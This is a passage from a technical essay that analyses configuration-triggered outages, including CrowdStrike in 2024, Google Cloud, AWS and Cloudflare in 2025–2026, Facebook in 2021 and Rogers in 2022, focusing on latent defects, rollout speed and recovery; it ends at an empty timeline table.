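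PCheck caught 44 of 58 latent errors, including all 20 in which the value had the wrong type or format or lay outside the permitted options. It missed 5 of the 19 errors in file locations, partly because programs sometimes combine a location with details from users' requests, which do not exist yet at startup. It also checks only that a file is accessible, so it would accept a corrupted one.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

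A latent configuration error is a wrong value that has no effect until the program uses it. In the CrowdStrike outage, the latent error was in the program itself, and a particular configuration value triggered it.

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a sensor, a program that runs on each customer's computer and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to its Windows sensors, and computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike restored the earlier content 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global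 Outage* (2024) lists airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the sectors disrupted.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure using three terms:

- A template type is a part of the sensor's compiled code that defines which pieces of information the sensor can examine for one sort of activity. It works like a blank form with numbered fields.
- A template instance is a completed form. CrowdStrike's detection engineers enter a pattern in each field to describe the behaviour that they want to find.
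- A channel file is the package that carries template instances to the sensors. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says that the company updates channel files several times a day.

A component of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads the channel file and compares the patterns with what is happening on the computer.

On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor with a new template type for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs on a Windows computer use to exchange data. The template type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code gave the interpreter only 20 values. No step in building the sensor compared the two numbers.

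Testing did not expose the mismatch because of wildcards, which are patterns that accept anything. If field 21 contains a wildcard, the interpreter does not need to read the twenty-first value, so it does not matter that the value is missing. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, and every template instance in them had a wildcard in field 21. On 5 March the company also ran a stress test, using an instance designed to match any possible value. This is a good way to check whether a template type overloads a computer, but it did not require the interpreter to read the missing value.

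CrowdStrike released the first template instance to customers later that day and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four worked, but each had a wildcard in field 21, so none of them used the field with the fault. Their success still looked like growing evidence that the template type was sound.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike deployed two more instances, aimed at named pipes that attackers had recently begun to use. One instance had a specific pattern in field 21. The company's Content Validator, which checks instances before release, passed it because the validator worked from the definition with 21 fields. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator. It is also a normal limit of schema checks, which compare an instance with its definition and so cannot detect a mismatch between the definition and the sensor's code.

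Running the new file in a sensor on a test machine would probably have exposed the problem, because the crash came at the next relevant notification from Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied instead on the March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier instances.

On each affected computer, the crash happened in a few steps:

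1. Windows notified Falcon's driver of activity such as a program creating a named pipe.
2. The driver prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input. Each led to a short record giving the location and length of a piece of text.
3. Following the pattern in the channel file, the interpreter went to the twenty-first place in the list. Because the list had only 20 entries, it read whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address.
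4. The code checked that this address was not empty. It was not empty, but it was not valid either, and Windows stopped when the interpreter tried to read from it.

This mistake is called an out-of-bounds read. In the crash that CrowdStrike published, the memory addresses show that the "twenty-first entry" was the start of the first input's record, which happened to come right after the list.

The same mistake in an ordinary program would usually have crashed only that program. Falcon's driver runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the mistake crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from faulty content, but the Windows debugger's crash report shows a type of memory fault that a program's error handling cannot intercept.

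The file reached so many computers because CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for this content. New versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither the staging nor the version choice applied to template instances, so customers who had chosen an older sensor still received the July file if the sensor was version 7.11 or later and online at the time.

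Some computers crashed again before they could download the restored file, because the faulty one was still on their disks and the driver loads early when Windows starts. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that the repair was to start the machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Microsoft published instructions and scripts and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. By 29 July, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update. CrowdStrike says the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

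### Whether the file was data or code

CrowdStrike has said repeatedly that the content in its channel files is configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". But Microsoft called the release a software update, and The Stack's *CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way* described computers "dynamically loading code in the kernel".

CrowdStrike has a reasonable case for calling the file configuration. The file holds fields and values, while the interpreter and the template types are compiled code that changes only with a new sensor release. Its name ends in .sys, like a Windows driver's, but it is not a driver. Because it holds only data, the file is also limited in what it can do. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) argues that an attacker could not have used the bug to run their own code or gain extra privileges, and says that outsiders reviewed this analysis.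 Machine instructions running in the kernel would have no comparable limits.

CrowdStrike's Content Interpreter acts on what the file contains. According to the company's own root cause analysis, the content "instructed the Content Interpreter to read the 21st entry". The patterns are regular expressions, which are small programs in a restricted language for matching text. A new pattern in field 21 changed which memory the kernel read, even though none of the compiled code had changed.

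The disagreement matters because CrowdStrike's testing depended on the distinction between code and data. Each new version of the sensor goes through Microsoft's Windows certification programme, which involves extensive tests. These tests use the channel files that are current at the time, so they don't cover files that CrowdStrike releases later. The content is data, but that is a poor reason to test it less. The amount of testing should depend on whether a new file can make the kernel do something it has never done before, as the July file could.

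### Why the crash needed both the file and the code

The defect in the sensor was harmless by itself. Version 7.11 had been available since February, and for almost five months no channel file had used the missing value. Computers that came online after 05:27 on 19 July had the same defective sensor but did not crash, because they received the restored file.

If the sensor code had supplied 21 values, the July file would also have been harmless, because the interpreter would have compared the twenty-first with the pattern, as the detection engineers intended. CrowdStrike later changed the code to supply 21 values, which it calls "the correct number of inputs". By the company's own account, then, the error was in the code rather than the definition, so the July file is another case of a correct value reaching a latent defect.

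CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which suggests that the update added a field. The longer analysis is more convincing because it traces the 21 fields to the template type's definition, which predated the July update.

Such mismatches between components are common. In the Azure study that The Morning Paper summarises, about a fifth of the severe incidents caused by bugs came from changes to data formats, typically because two parts of a service were built on different assumptions about the data they shared. The CrowdStrike outage would therefore be classed under configuration by its trigger, but perhaps not by its root cause.

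CrowdStrike changed the validator to accept only wildcards in field 21, and on 25 July it added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list. Either change would have prevented the crash. But the interpreter check had to reach customers in a new sensor release, which CrowdStrike promised by 9 August, three weeks after the outage. Until customers installed that release, their sensors still had the defect, and the validator's new rule kept channel files from triggering it.

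## Configuration written by software and sent everywhere at once

The harm from a bad change depends partly on how many servers receive it before anyone notices. In 2025, Google and Cloudflare both had outages in which a change reached their servers around the world within seconds. In several of the large configuration outages of 2025 and 2026, a program wrote the faulty configuration, so no person read it before it went out.

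### Why changes go everywhere within seconds

Some settings work only if they are the same everywhere. Google sets global quotas on how much of each cloud service a customer may use, so it copies quota changes to every region almost instantly. A website owner who blocks an attacker needs the block to work in every city the attacker's traffic might pass through, so Cloudflare sends new security rules to most of its network within seconds.

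Cloudflare's own changes also went through Quicksilver. The same speed is much riskier for these changes because a mistake by Cloudflare can harm every customer's websites, while a customer's mistake normally harms only their own.

A rough measure of harm shows how much protection a staged release gives:

harm = share of traffic affected × minutes until engineers undo the change

Cloudflare (2025) reported that its outage of 5 December affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. That is equivalent to losing all of its traffic for 7 minutes. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change went out, but the change had reached the whole network two minutes earlier.

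If the change had gone to 1% of servers first, and the system had reversed it within a minute of the same alert, the loss would have been 0.28 × 0.01 × 4 minutes, or less than a second of Cloudflare's total traffic. That estimate is optimistic, because 1% of servers produce fewer errors, which might have delayed the alert. Even if the trial had run for the full 25 minutes, the loss would have been a hundredth of the real one.

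Fast distribution also reduces the benefit of running copies of a service in several regions, the usual defence against hardware failure. If each of three regions had a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were independent, all three would fail on the same day about once in a billion days. But a bad setting sent to all three at once can break them together, and adding a fourth region that receives the same setting would not help.

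ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet connections, drew a similar contrast from two outages. In *Network World*, Dubie quotes its conclusion that infrastructure failures tend to be regional, while configuration errors typically hit all regions at once. Two outages are thin evidence for a general rule, but there is good reason to expect the pattern, because a faulty configuration file can be copied to every region, whereas a power cut is local.

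### Files that no person reads

At Facebook in 2015, a colleague reviewed each engineer's configuration change. Nobody can review every change this way when a program writes a new version every few minutes. Cloudflare's bot detection depended on a file that a program regenerated every five minutes, and the company sent each version to its whole network.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar problem with DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, services like its database DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records. Software updates them as AWS adds machines, hardware fails and traffic shifts. A person could not read all these changes in time, and would nearly always find nothing wrong.

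People can still review the program that writes the configuration, but its output also depends on the data it reads, which may change long after the review. An engineer who alters a database may not know that another team's program builds configuration from it. Her change looks small and sensible, and she never sees its effect on the configuration file.

Companies also tend to trust files that their own software produces. Programmers usually write code that checks customers' input carefully, because a customer might submit anything. Cloudflare (2025) promised only after its November outage to check its own generated configuration files just as carefully.

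There are still good reasons to automate this work, since programs don't mistype numbers and can redirect traffic from a failed machine faster than an engineer could. AWS designed its DNS automation to recover from many kinds of fault without help. But a program can repeat a mistake for as long as it keeps running.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Every request to a website behind Cloudflare passes through a program called the core proxy, which applies the website's rules. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a human or an automated program, and website owners can block requests that look automated. The model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features. Its feature file listed about 60 of them at the time.

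The program that wrote the file got its list of features from ClickHouse, database software that can spread one large table over many machines. Users query a combined table in a database named "default", and ClickHouse collects the answer from the underlying pieces in another database named "r0". Until that day, a user who requested a list of columns saw only those in "default".

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the columns in "r0". Queries had been reaching the underlying pieces through a shared account. The engineers wanted each query to run under its own user's account so that they could set limits for each user and keep one person's bad query from affecting everyone else's.

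The feature program's query requested the name and type of every column in a table without specifying the database. This had worked because only one database had been visible. After the permission change, the query returned the columns once from "default" and again from "r0". The program treated each row as a feature, so it wrote a file with duplicate features.

The proxy sets aside memory for the features in advance to run faster, and it had room for 200. The bad file exceeded that limit. The code that checked the limit returned an error, and the next step used a function that stops the program when it receives an error. Visitors to many websites then saw an error page from Cloudflare.

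Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. It says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is 120, well under the limit of 200. Either the file more than tripled, or the 60 counts something different from the 200. Elsewhere Cloudflare writes that the change "more than" doubled the rows, which may explain part of the gap. The explanation of the crash does not depend on these figures, but they leave it unclear how much spare room the limit provided.

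The company was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the file caused problems on both. Customers on the new version got the error pages. On the old version, websites stayed up, but every request received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

For a while the network kept failing and recovering because Cloudflare was applying the permission change to its database machines gradually. Every five minutes, the feature program's query ran on some part of the cluster. If that part had the new permissions, the program produced a bad file and the proxies failed. Otherwise it produced a good file and they recovered. Once every database machine had the new permissions, the network stayed down.

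Cloudflare applied the permission change gradually, which was good practice, but this did not limit the harm because the stages divided its database machines instead of its users. When half the machines had changed, about half the new files would have been bad, and each bad file went to the whole network. All the traffic that relied on Bot Management was therefore at risk intermittently, whereas a staged release would normally put only part of the traffic at risk, though continuously. The gradual change also made the outage harder to understand.

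Internal errors do not usually go away by themselves and come back, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. They knew of a recent series of very large attacks, known as Aisuru, that flooded networks with traffic. The company's status page, which runs entirely outside Cloudflare's network, also went down at about the same time. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think that someone was attacking both.

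The first visible symptom was also misleading. Workers KV, a data storage service that relies on the proxy, was responding badly, so engineers spent time redirecting its traffic and limiting accounts. Cloudflare's timeline gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem |
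| 13:05 | Engineers move Workers KV and Access, a login service, to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier version |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

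Identifying the file took a little over two hours from the first errors, and replacing it took another 53 minutes. The cause was hard to find partly because the permission change looked unrelated to bot detection.

The start and length of the outage are less certain than the table suggests. Cloudflare's main text gives 11:20 as the start. A month later, Cloudflare said the failure lasted approximately two hours and ten minutes, but 14:30 is at least three hours after both 11:20 and the start time in the table.

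Cloudflare also names the permission change as the trigger in its summary but the feature file in its timeline. The file is the better choice, because visitors noticed nothing for at least fifteen minutes after the permission change. Permissions are a kind of configuration too, so the outage began with a configuration change either way.

Some customers may have made risky configuration changes of their own to get around the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, including who approved emergency changes to DNS or routing and whether there was a plan to undo them.

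### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Five months earlier, Google had carefully released new code, then triggered a hidden fault in it with data that spread instantly. Ventrata, whose online checkout failed during the resulting outage, republished Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes the key passages in the same words, which is some evidence that the copy is accurate.

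Requests to Google Cloud's services must pass authorisation and quota checks made by a program named Service Control. It runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database. On 29 May, Google's engineers added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. But the part of the code that later failed ran only if a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release.

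At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and copies reached every region within seconds. The new code followed a null pointer and had no error handling for it, so Service Control crashed. It kept restarting and crashing because the policy was still in the database.

Google's engineers had prepared a "red button" that could turn off the new checks. They identified the cause within ten minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a larger region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to about two hours and 40 minutes.

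It is not certain whether a person or a program wrote the blank fields. The only direct evidence is Google's early notice, reproduced in TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025), in which Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update". That suggests a program made the change. In its full report, Google wrote only that a policy change "was inserted". It also said it froze manual policy pushes afterwards, so people could evidently make such changes too.

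Google admits that the new code lacked error handling, and this explains the outage more convincingly than the lack of a feature flag. Google believes a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, because engineers would have turned the code on gradually, starting with internal projects. But the crash also required a policy with blank fields. If no such policy had existed during staging, engineers could have turned the flag on everywhere without trouble, and one could still have crashed every region later.

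The failure spread to companies that were not Google's customers, because Cloudflare relied on Google for some of its services and other companies relied on Cloudflare. ThousandEyes' *The Top Internet Outages of 2025* describes this as a three-tier cascade.

### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

The AWS outage began when software deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and they could not connect to it without an address.

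Two kinds of program manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The Planner watches the load balancers, machines that share out incoming traffic, and regularly writes a new plan for which of them should receive it. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, pick up the plans and apply them to the DNS records. They work independently, so that the others can continue if one fails. On 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

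1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan already in force, and began to update the records.
2. Unusual delays slowed it down. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to all the records. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.
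4. At about the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached the record for the region's main DynamoDB address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was by now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use, and so removed every network address from the record.

This is a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which programs happen to act. It is hard to find by testing because each program worked correctly alone, and the two worked correctly together unless one was very slow. The old plan would have passed a schema check, since it was valid when the Planner wrote it. A rule against leaving an important record empty might have prevented the harm.

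The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. Other services took much longer to recover, mostly because they had fallen behind while DynamoDB was unavailable. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 pm, more than fourteen hours after it began.

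The race condition existed before the incident, so it is better described as the root cause, although AWS writes that this latent defect triggered the incident. The trigger was the delayed Enactor's write followed by the clean-up. No person had made a change, so an engineer checking a log of recent human changes would have found nothing to reverse.

The outage also differs from those at Google and Cloudflare because the bad record covered a single region, Northern Virginia. According to Dubie, the outage still spread worldwide because some global services depended on that region. AWS's account supports part of this. For about an hour and a half, some customers in all regions could not log in to Redshift, its data analysis service, because a defect made it rely on Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they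 lagged behind, so separating the regions did limit the harm.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare had another outage seventeen days after the one in November. The company attributes it to an effort to protect customers from a flaw in React, but the connection is indirect. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory and inspects it for attacks. Engineers were increasing the size of that part from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte to match the default limit for applications that use Next.js, a framework built on React.

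They rolled out the increase gradually. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off, using the global configuration system, which does not roll out changes in stages.

The tool used rules with an unusual action, "execute", which runs another set of rules. To turn the tool off, the engineers used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. They followed the written procedure, and Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The proxy correctly skipped the rule but then tried to process its results, and the missing value caused an error. The bug had been in the code for many years.

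Only websites that used the old proxy together with a particular set of Cloudflare's firewall rules failed. The new proxy does not have the bug because it is written in Rust, which prevents this kind of mistake. In the November outage, websites on the new proxy had shown error pages, while those on the old one had kept running with wrong bot scores, so neither proxy was safer in both outages.

The engineers used the slow process for the change they considered important and the fast one for the change they considered harmless. Their judgement was wrong but reasonable, since turning off an unused test tool sounds safer than changing how a firewall reads every request. This is an argument for staging routine changes even when engineers see no risk in them. Cloudflare had been working on staged configuration changes since November but had not finished. It later extended staging to data files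 like the one in November and control flags like the one in December.

### Comparable outages in 2026

Most of the big cloud outages of 2026 had causes other than configuration. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) gives causes for nine of the 18 incidents a tracker counted between January and 10 November. Seven came from power or cooling problems or physical damage, including drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Middle East. Another was a software bug or automation failure at Microsoft. The ninth, at Cloudflare on 20 February, began when a program deleted configuration.

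Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, or prefixes. Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for these prefixes, and if it withdraws the announcement, it stops receiving that traffic. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. This was risky, so as part of improvements after the 2025 outages, engineers wrote a task to regularly find and remove prefixes due for deletion.

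The task's request for that list included the label "pending_delete" but gave it no value. The program that answered the request treated the empty value as a missing label and returned every customer prefix. The task then started deleting them all, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products.

Each deletion took effect across the network immediately, but the task worked through the list gradually. It ran from 17:56 UTC until an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, and at that rate it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Tuber and Trumic point out that the gradual pace spared the other customers. But the task had no checks between deletions and nothing to stop it automatically, so it was not a staged rollout.

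Some customers restored their own prefixes through Cloudflare's website. About 300 prefixes took longer because the task had also removed their settings. Engineers finished restoring them at 23:03, five hours and seven minutes after the first withdrawals, although Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes.

An analyst could also reasonably classify the February outage as a code failure triggered by a binary push, because engineers had shipped the faulty task in an ordinary software release ten minutes before it began deleting anything. But the damage was to configuration data, and reversing the release would not have restored it.

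On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide for almost 24 hours, in an outage that spread through server load rather than configuration. According to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), a defect from a July update had no effect until the load on the servers rose, partly because Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, had switched its traffic back to them. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that about 14% of server capacity was offline for unrelated reasons. The switch by Teams was a routing change, but the failure took many hours to spread.

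A GitHub outage of nearly eight hours began with a wrong setting that was already in place. ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* reports that a rule for adding capacity monitored the main program but not a helper program beside it. When traffic reached a new peak, the helper hit its limit and GitHub's systems did not add capacity. Rolling out configuration changes in stages would not help with a setting like this, which can look correct until traffic grows.

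### How the outages compare

| Outage | Who or what wrote the configuration | Time to full effect | Latent defect | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Probably a program (the early notice calls the update automated) | Seconds, worldwide | New quota checks could not handle blank fields | 40 minutes to turn off the checks everywhere; up to about 2 h 40 min in one large region |
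| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | Programs (Planner and Enactors) | Immediate, in one region | Race condition between two Enactors | 2 h 37 min for the DNS records; about 14 h 30 min for most services |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A program, after engineers changed database permissions | Seconds for each bad file, though good files alternated with bad ones at first | Query that did not name its database; proxy that stopped when the file was too large | About 3 h for most traffic; about 5 h 40 min for everything |
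| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Engineers | About one minute | Old proxy could not handle a disabled "execute" rule | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | A program (the clean-up task) | Never complete; a quarter of customers' prefixes in 50 minutes | Empty value treated as a request for everything | 5 h 7 min by the timeline |

Programs wrote the configuration in at least three of the five outages, and probably in four. These outages do not show that machine-written configuration is more dangerous than human-written configuration, because none of the companies has published how many of its programs' changes went well. Operators also chose to explain these five outages publicly, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

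In four of the outages, something was missing. Google's policy had blank fields, AWS's record lost its addresses, the December killswitch left the proxy without a result, and the February task sent a label without a value. A person filling in a form would probably notice an empty box, but a program carries on unless a programmer has told it to do otherwise. In November the file held too much, and the proxy's code was unprepared for that too.

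The operators' accounts agree that speed contributed to the outages. Cloudflare is the most explicit, naming the ability to change configuration globally within seconds as the main thing its November and December outages had in common. But that speed also shortened the December outage. Engineers reversed the killswitch at 09:11, and by 09:12 the old setting had reached the whole network and traffic had recovered.

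## Why undoing a bad change can take hours

Cloudflare could quickly undo its change of 5 December 2025 because the system that had sent out the faulty setting still worked. A rollback is also a configuration push, so it needs a working route to the broken machines. Some changes break that route, and engineers may then know exactly what to restore but have no way to deliver it.

This happened to Facebook on 4 October 2021 and to Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, on 8 July 2022. Facebook's outage lasted about six hours and Rogers' about 26. Most failures are much shorter. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 100 postmortems of serious failures in Google's networks over two years and found that 80% lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. Google wrote postmortems only for new kinds of failure, and engineers probably fix familiar ones faster, so the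 usual failure may be shorter still.

### How one network finds another

The internet consists of many separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver to. Each network announces its prefixes, or blocks of addresses, to its neighbours, which pass the announcements on until routers around the world have a path to each block. If the network withdraws an announcement, other routers delete that path and have nowhere to send the traffic unless another announcement covers the same addresses.

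Prefixes come in different sizes and can overlap. A /24 prefix fixes 24 of an address's 32 bits, leaving 8 free, so it covers 2⁸ = 256 addresses. A /17 covers 2¹⁵ = 32,768. When an address falls within two overlapping prefixes, a router with paths for both uses the path for the prefix that covers fewer addresses.

People use names, which DNS (the Domain Name System) translates into addresses. A phone sends its DNS query to a resolver, often one that its internet provider runs. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it queries the name servers that hold the official records for that name. DNS depends on BGP because a resolver can reach a name server only if some network announces a route to it. Facebook ran four name servers of its own, each made up of many machines.

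### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's backbone is the private network that links its data centres over tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. When someone opens the app, the request goes to a small facility nearby, which passes it over the backbone to a large data centre that holds the data. Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable or update a router, and the outage began during one of these jobs.

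Facebook (2021) published a detailed account the next day. A command meant to assess available backbone capacity instead took down every connection in the backbone, which cut off all the data centres. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands and stop dangerous ones, but a bug let this one through.

The small facilities also housed the name servers, which Facebook had set up to withdraw their BGP announcements whenever they could not reach the data centres. This rule makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because users' queries then go to a healthy one. On 4 October every facility lost its connection to the data centres at the same time, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but nobody outside could reach them. The rule did not cause the outage, because users could not have loaded anything from the disconnected data centres anyway. Facebook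 says the loss of DNS made it worse, though.

Outside measurements by the monitoring company ThousandEyes, reported in *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021), support this account. At about 15:39 UTC, Facebook withdrew hundreds of prefixes and immediately restored nearly all of them, but not those for its name servers. One large internet carrier had 309 Facebook prefixes in its routing table at noon and still had 259 (84%) at 16:00. The remaining routes included a /17 block containing the addresses of two of the four name servers. Traffic followed that route to the edge of Facebook's network, which dropped it. ThousandEyes also saw connection errors just before DNS failed. These observations suggest a fault deeper inside the network, and Medina wrote most of her analysis before she knew the cause.

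Facebook's engineers normally reach the data centres over the company's own network, which was down. Large operators keep a second way in, called out-of-band access, for use when the main network fails. Facebook's was down too, and the company did not explain why. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages.

The company therefore sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook had made the routers difficult to modify even with physical access. Engineers had to activate the secure access procedures, which took extra time, before they could confirm the problem and restore the backbone. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* repeats press reports that engineers could not get into the buildings at all. But Facebook's published account describes a delay, and its spokesman declined to add to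 it.

Facebook considers the strict security worth the slower recovery, because the protection works every day and such outages should be rare. That reasoning is reasonable for locks and router hardening. It is less convincing for the failure of out-of-band access, which is meant to work when the main network is down, although any extra way in also gives attackers another target.

Facebook could not have ended the outage by moving its DNS records to another company's name servers. Resolvers could cache the list of Facebook's name servers for two days, so Medina estimates that some users might have waited that long for the move to take effect. The new servers would also have given users the addresses of data centres that were still offline.

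Restoring the services suddenly could have endangered the electrical systems and the caches, which hold copies of frequently used data, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Demand had also built up as apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages, so resolvers handled 30 times as many queries as usual, according to Martinho and Strickx in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes another observer, who saw stray DNS traffic rise by 40% worldwide. The two figures are so far apart that they must describe different traffic, and the thirtyfold rise probably covers only queries for Facebook's own names.

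Facebook restored the load gradually, drawing on its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never practised losing the backbone, but the services came back without another system-wide failure.

Sources differ on how long this took. Martinho and Strickx, who work at Cloudflare, saw Facebook's name become available again at 21:20 UTC, five hours and 40 minutes after the trouble started. Medina's main analysis puts the return of DNS at about 22:20 and the end of the incident at 22:45, more than seven hours after the start. But according to an update in the same article, posted at 22:15 UTC that day, most users could already reach the site, so the later times are probably an hour too late. Subtracting an hour puts the return of DNS at about 21:20 and the end of the incident at about 21:45, which fits the six hours given by Meta, Facebook's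 parent company.

### Whether a command is a configuration change

Facebook described the trigger in two ways. In its first notice, Facebook (2021) blamed "configuration changes on the backbone routers" and called the root cause "a faulty configuration change". The company updated that notice on 5 October, but the phrase about the routers was already there on the night of the outage, when Krebs on Security quoted it. In its detailed account a day later, Facebook did not mention configuration and attributed the outage to a command issued during maintenance.

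The two versions are compatible if the command changed settings on the routers. A year later, a Meta engineer combined them in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), which refers to "configuration changes from commands issued as part of routine infrastructure maintenance". Draining a router means moving traffic off it so that engineers can work on it, and the title implies that the command did this to the whole backbone at once.

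If configuration is anything that can alter a running system without a binary push, the command was a configuration change. It was an unusual one because it was meant only to measure the network. An engineer who edits a setting knows that something will change and can ask a colleague to check the new value. Here there was probably no new value to check, which made the audit tool more important.

The change that Facebook's first notice calls the root cause is better described as the trigger. Stronger candidates for the root cause are the latent bug in the audit tool and a design that let one command affect every backbone link. Two security specialists quoted in Communications of the ACM emphasise the design. Fred Cohen argues that no single act should have such consequences and that a network needs redundant safeguards because all tools have bugs. He has a good case, since nothing stopped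 the command once the audit tool had failed. Johnny Young infers that a hacker inside the network could have taken it all down with one command. That may be true, but Facebook did not say what permissions the command required.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

The Rogers outage cut off more than 12 million customers, including businesses that relied on it for electronic payments, and left many people unable to call 911. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The consultants relied mainly on Rogers' answers, and the public version has many redactions, but it covers the recovery in far more detail than Facebook's account.

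The central routers of Rogers' core network carried both its mobile and landline traffic. The company was upgrading this core in seven phases. At 4:43 am Eastern time, during the sixth phase, staff cleaning up configuration files deleted a filter from the configuration of the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core.

The distribution routers had learned the routes to the rest of the internet through BGP. Inside its own network, Rogers used a different protocol, OSPF, to share routes between routers. The filter controlled which BGP routes passed into OSPF. Once it was gone, the routers' standard configuration let every route through, and the distribution routers flooded the core with routes. The core routers ran out of memory and processing power and crashed within minutes. A limit on how many routes they would accept could have prevented the crash, but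 Rogers had not set one.

The configuration was still valid without the filter, so it would have passed a syntax check. Rogers audited changes before making them, but the audit did not flag the deletion.

Rogers had stricter checks, but the change that deleted the filter was exempt because the company had rated it "Low" risk. Changes with that rating needed no laboratory test, senior approval or extra scrutiny. Rogers had rated the first change in the series "High" and later ones "Medium", but the algorithm that calculated the rating lowered it because earlier changes had succeeded. Xona Partners considers the "Low" rating contrary to industry norms, under which any change to how BGP routes enter the internal network is high risk.

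Five successful phases are good evidence that a sixth will succeed only if it does much the same thing. Deleting a route filter can fail in its own way, and success with other changes does little to rule that out. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake when it relied on the success of earlier template instances, which never used the faulty field.

The core's failure also cut remote staff off from the equipment they needed to repair, because Rogers' management network ran over the same core. The operations centre had no backup connection through another company. Many staff also used Rogers phones and home internet, so they could not easily call each other. Nearly five hours after the outage began, the company had to send SIM cards from rival operators to its sites.

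| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
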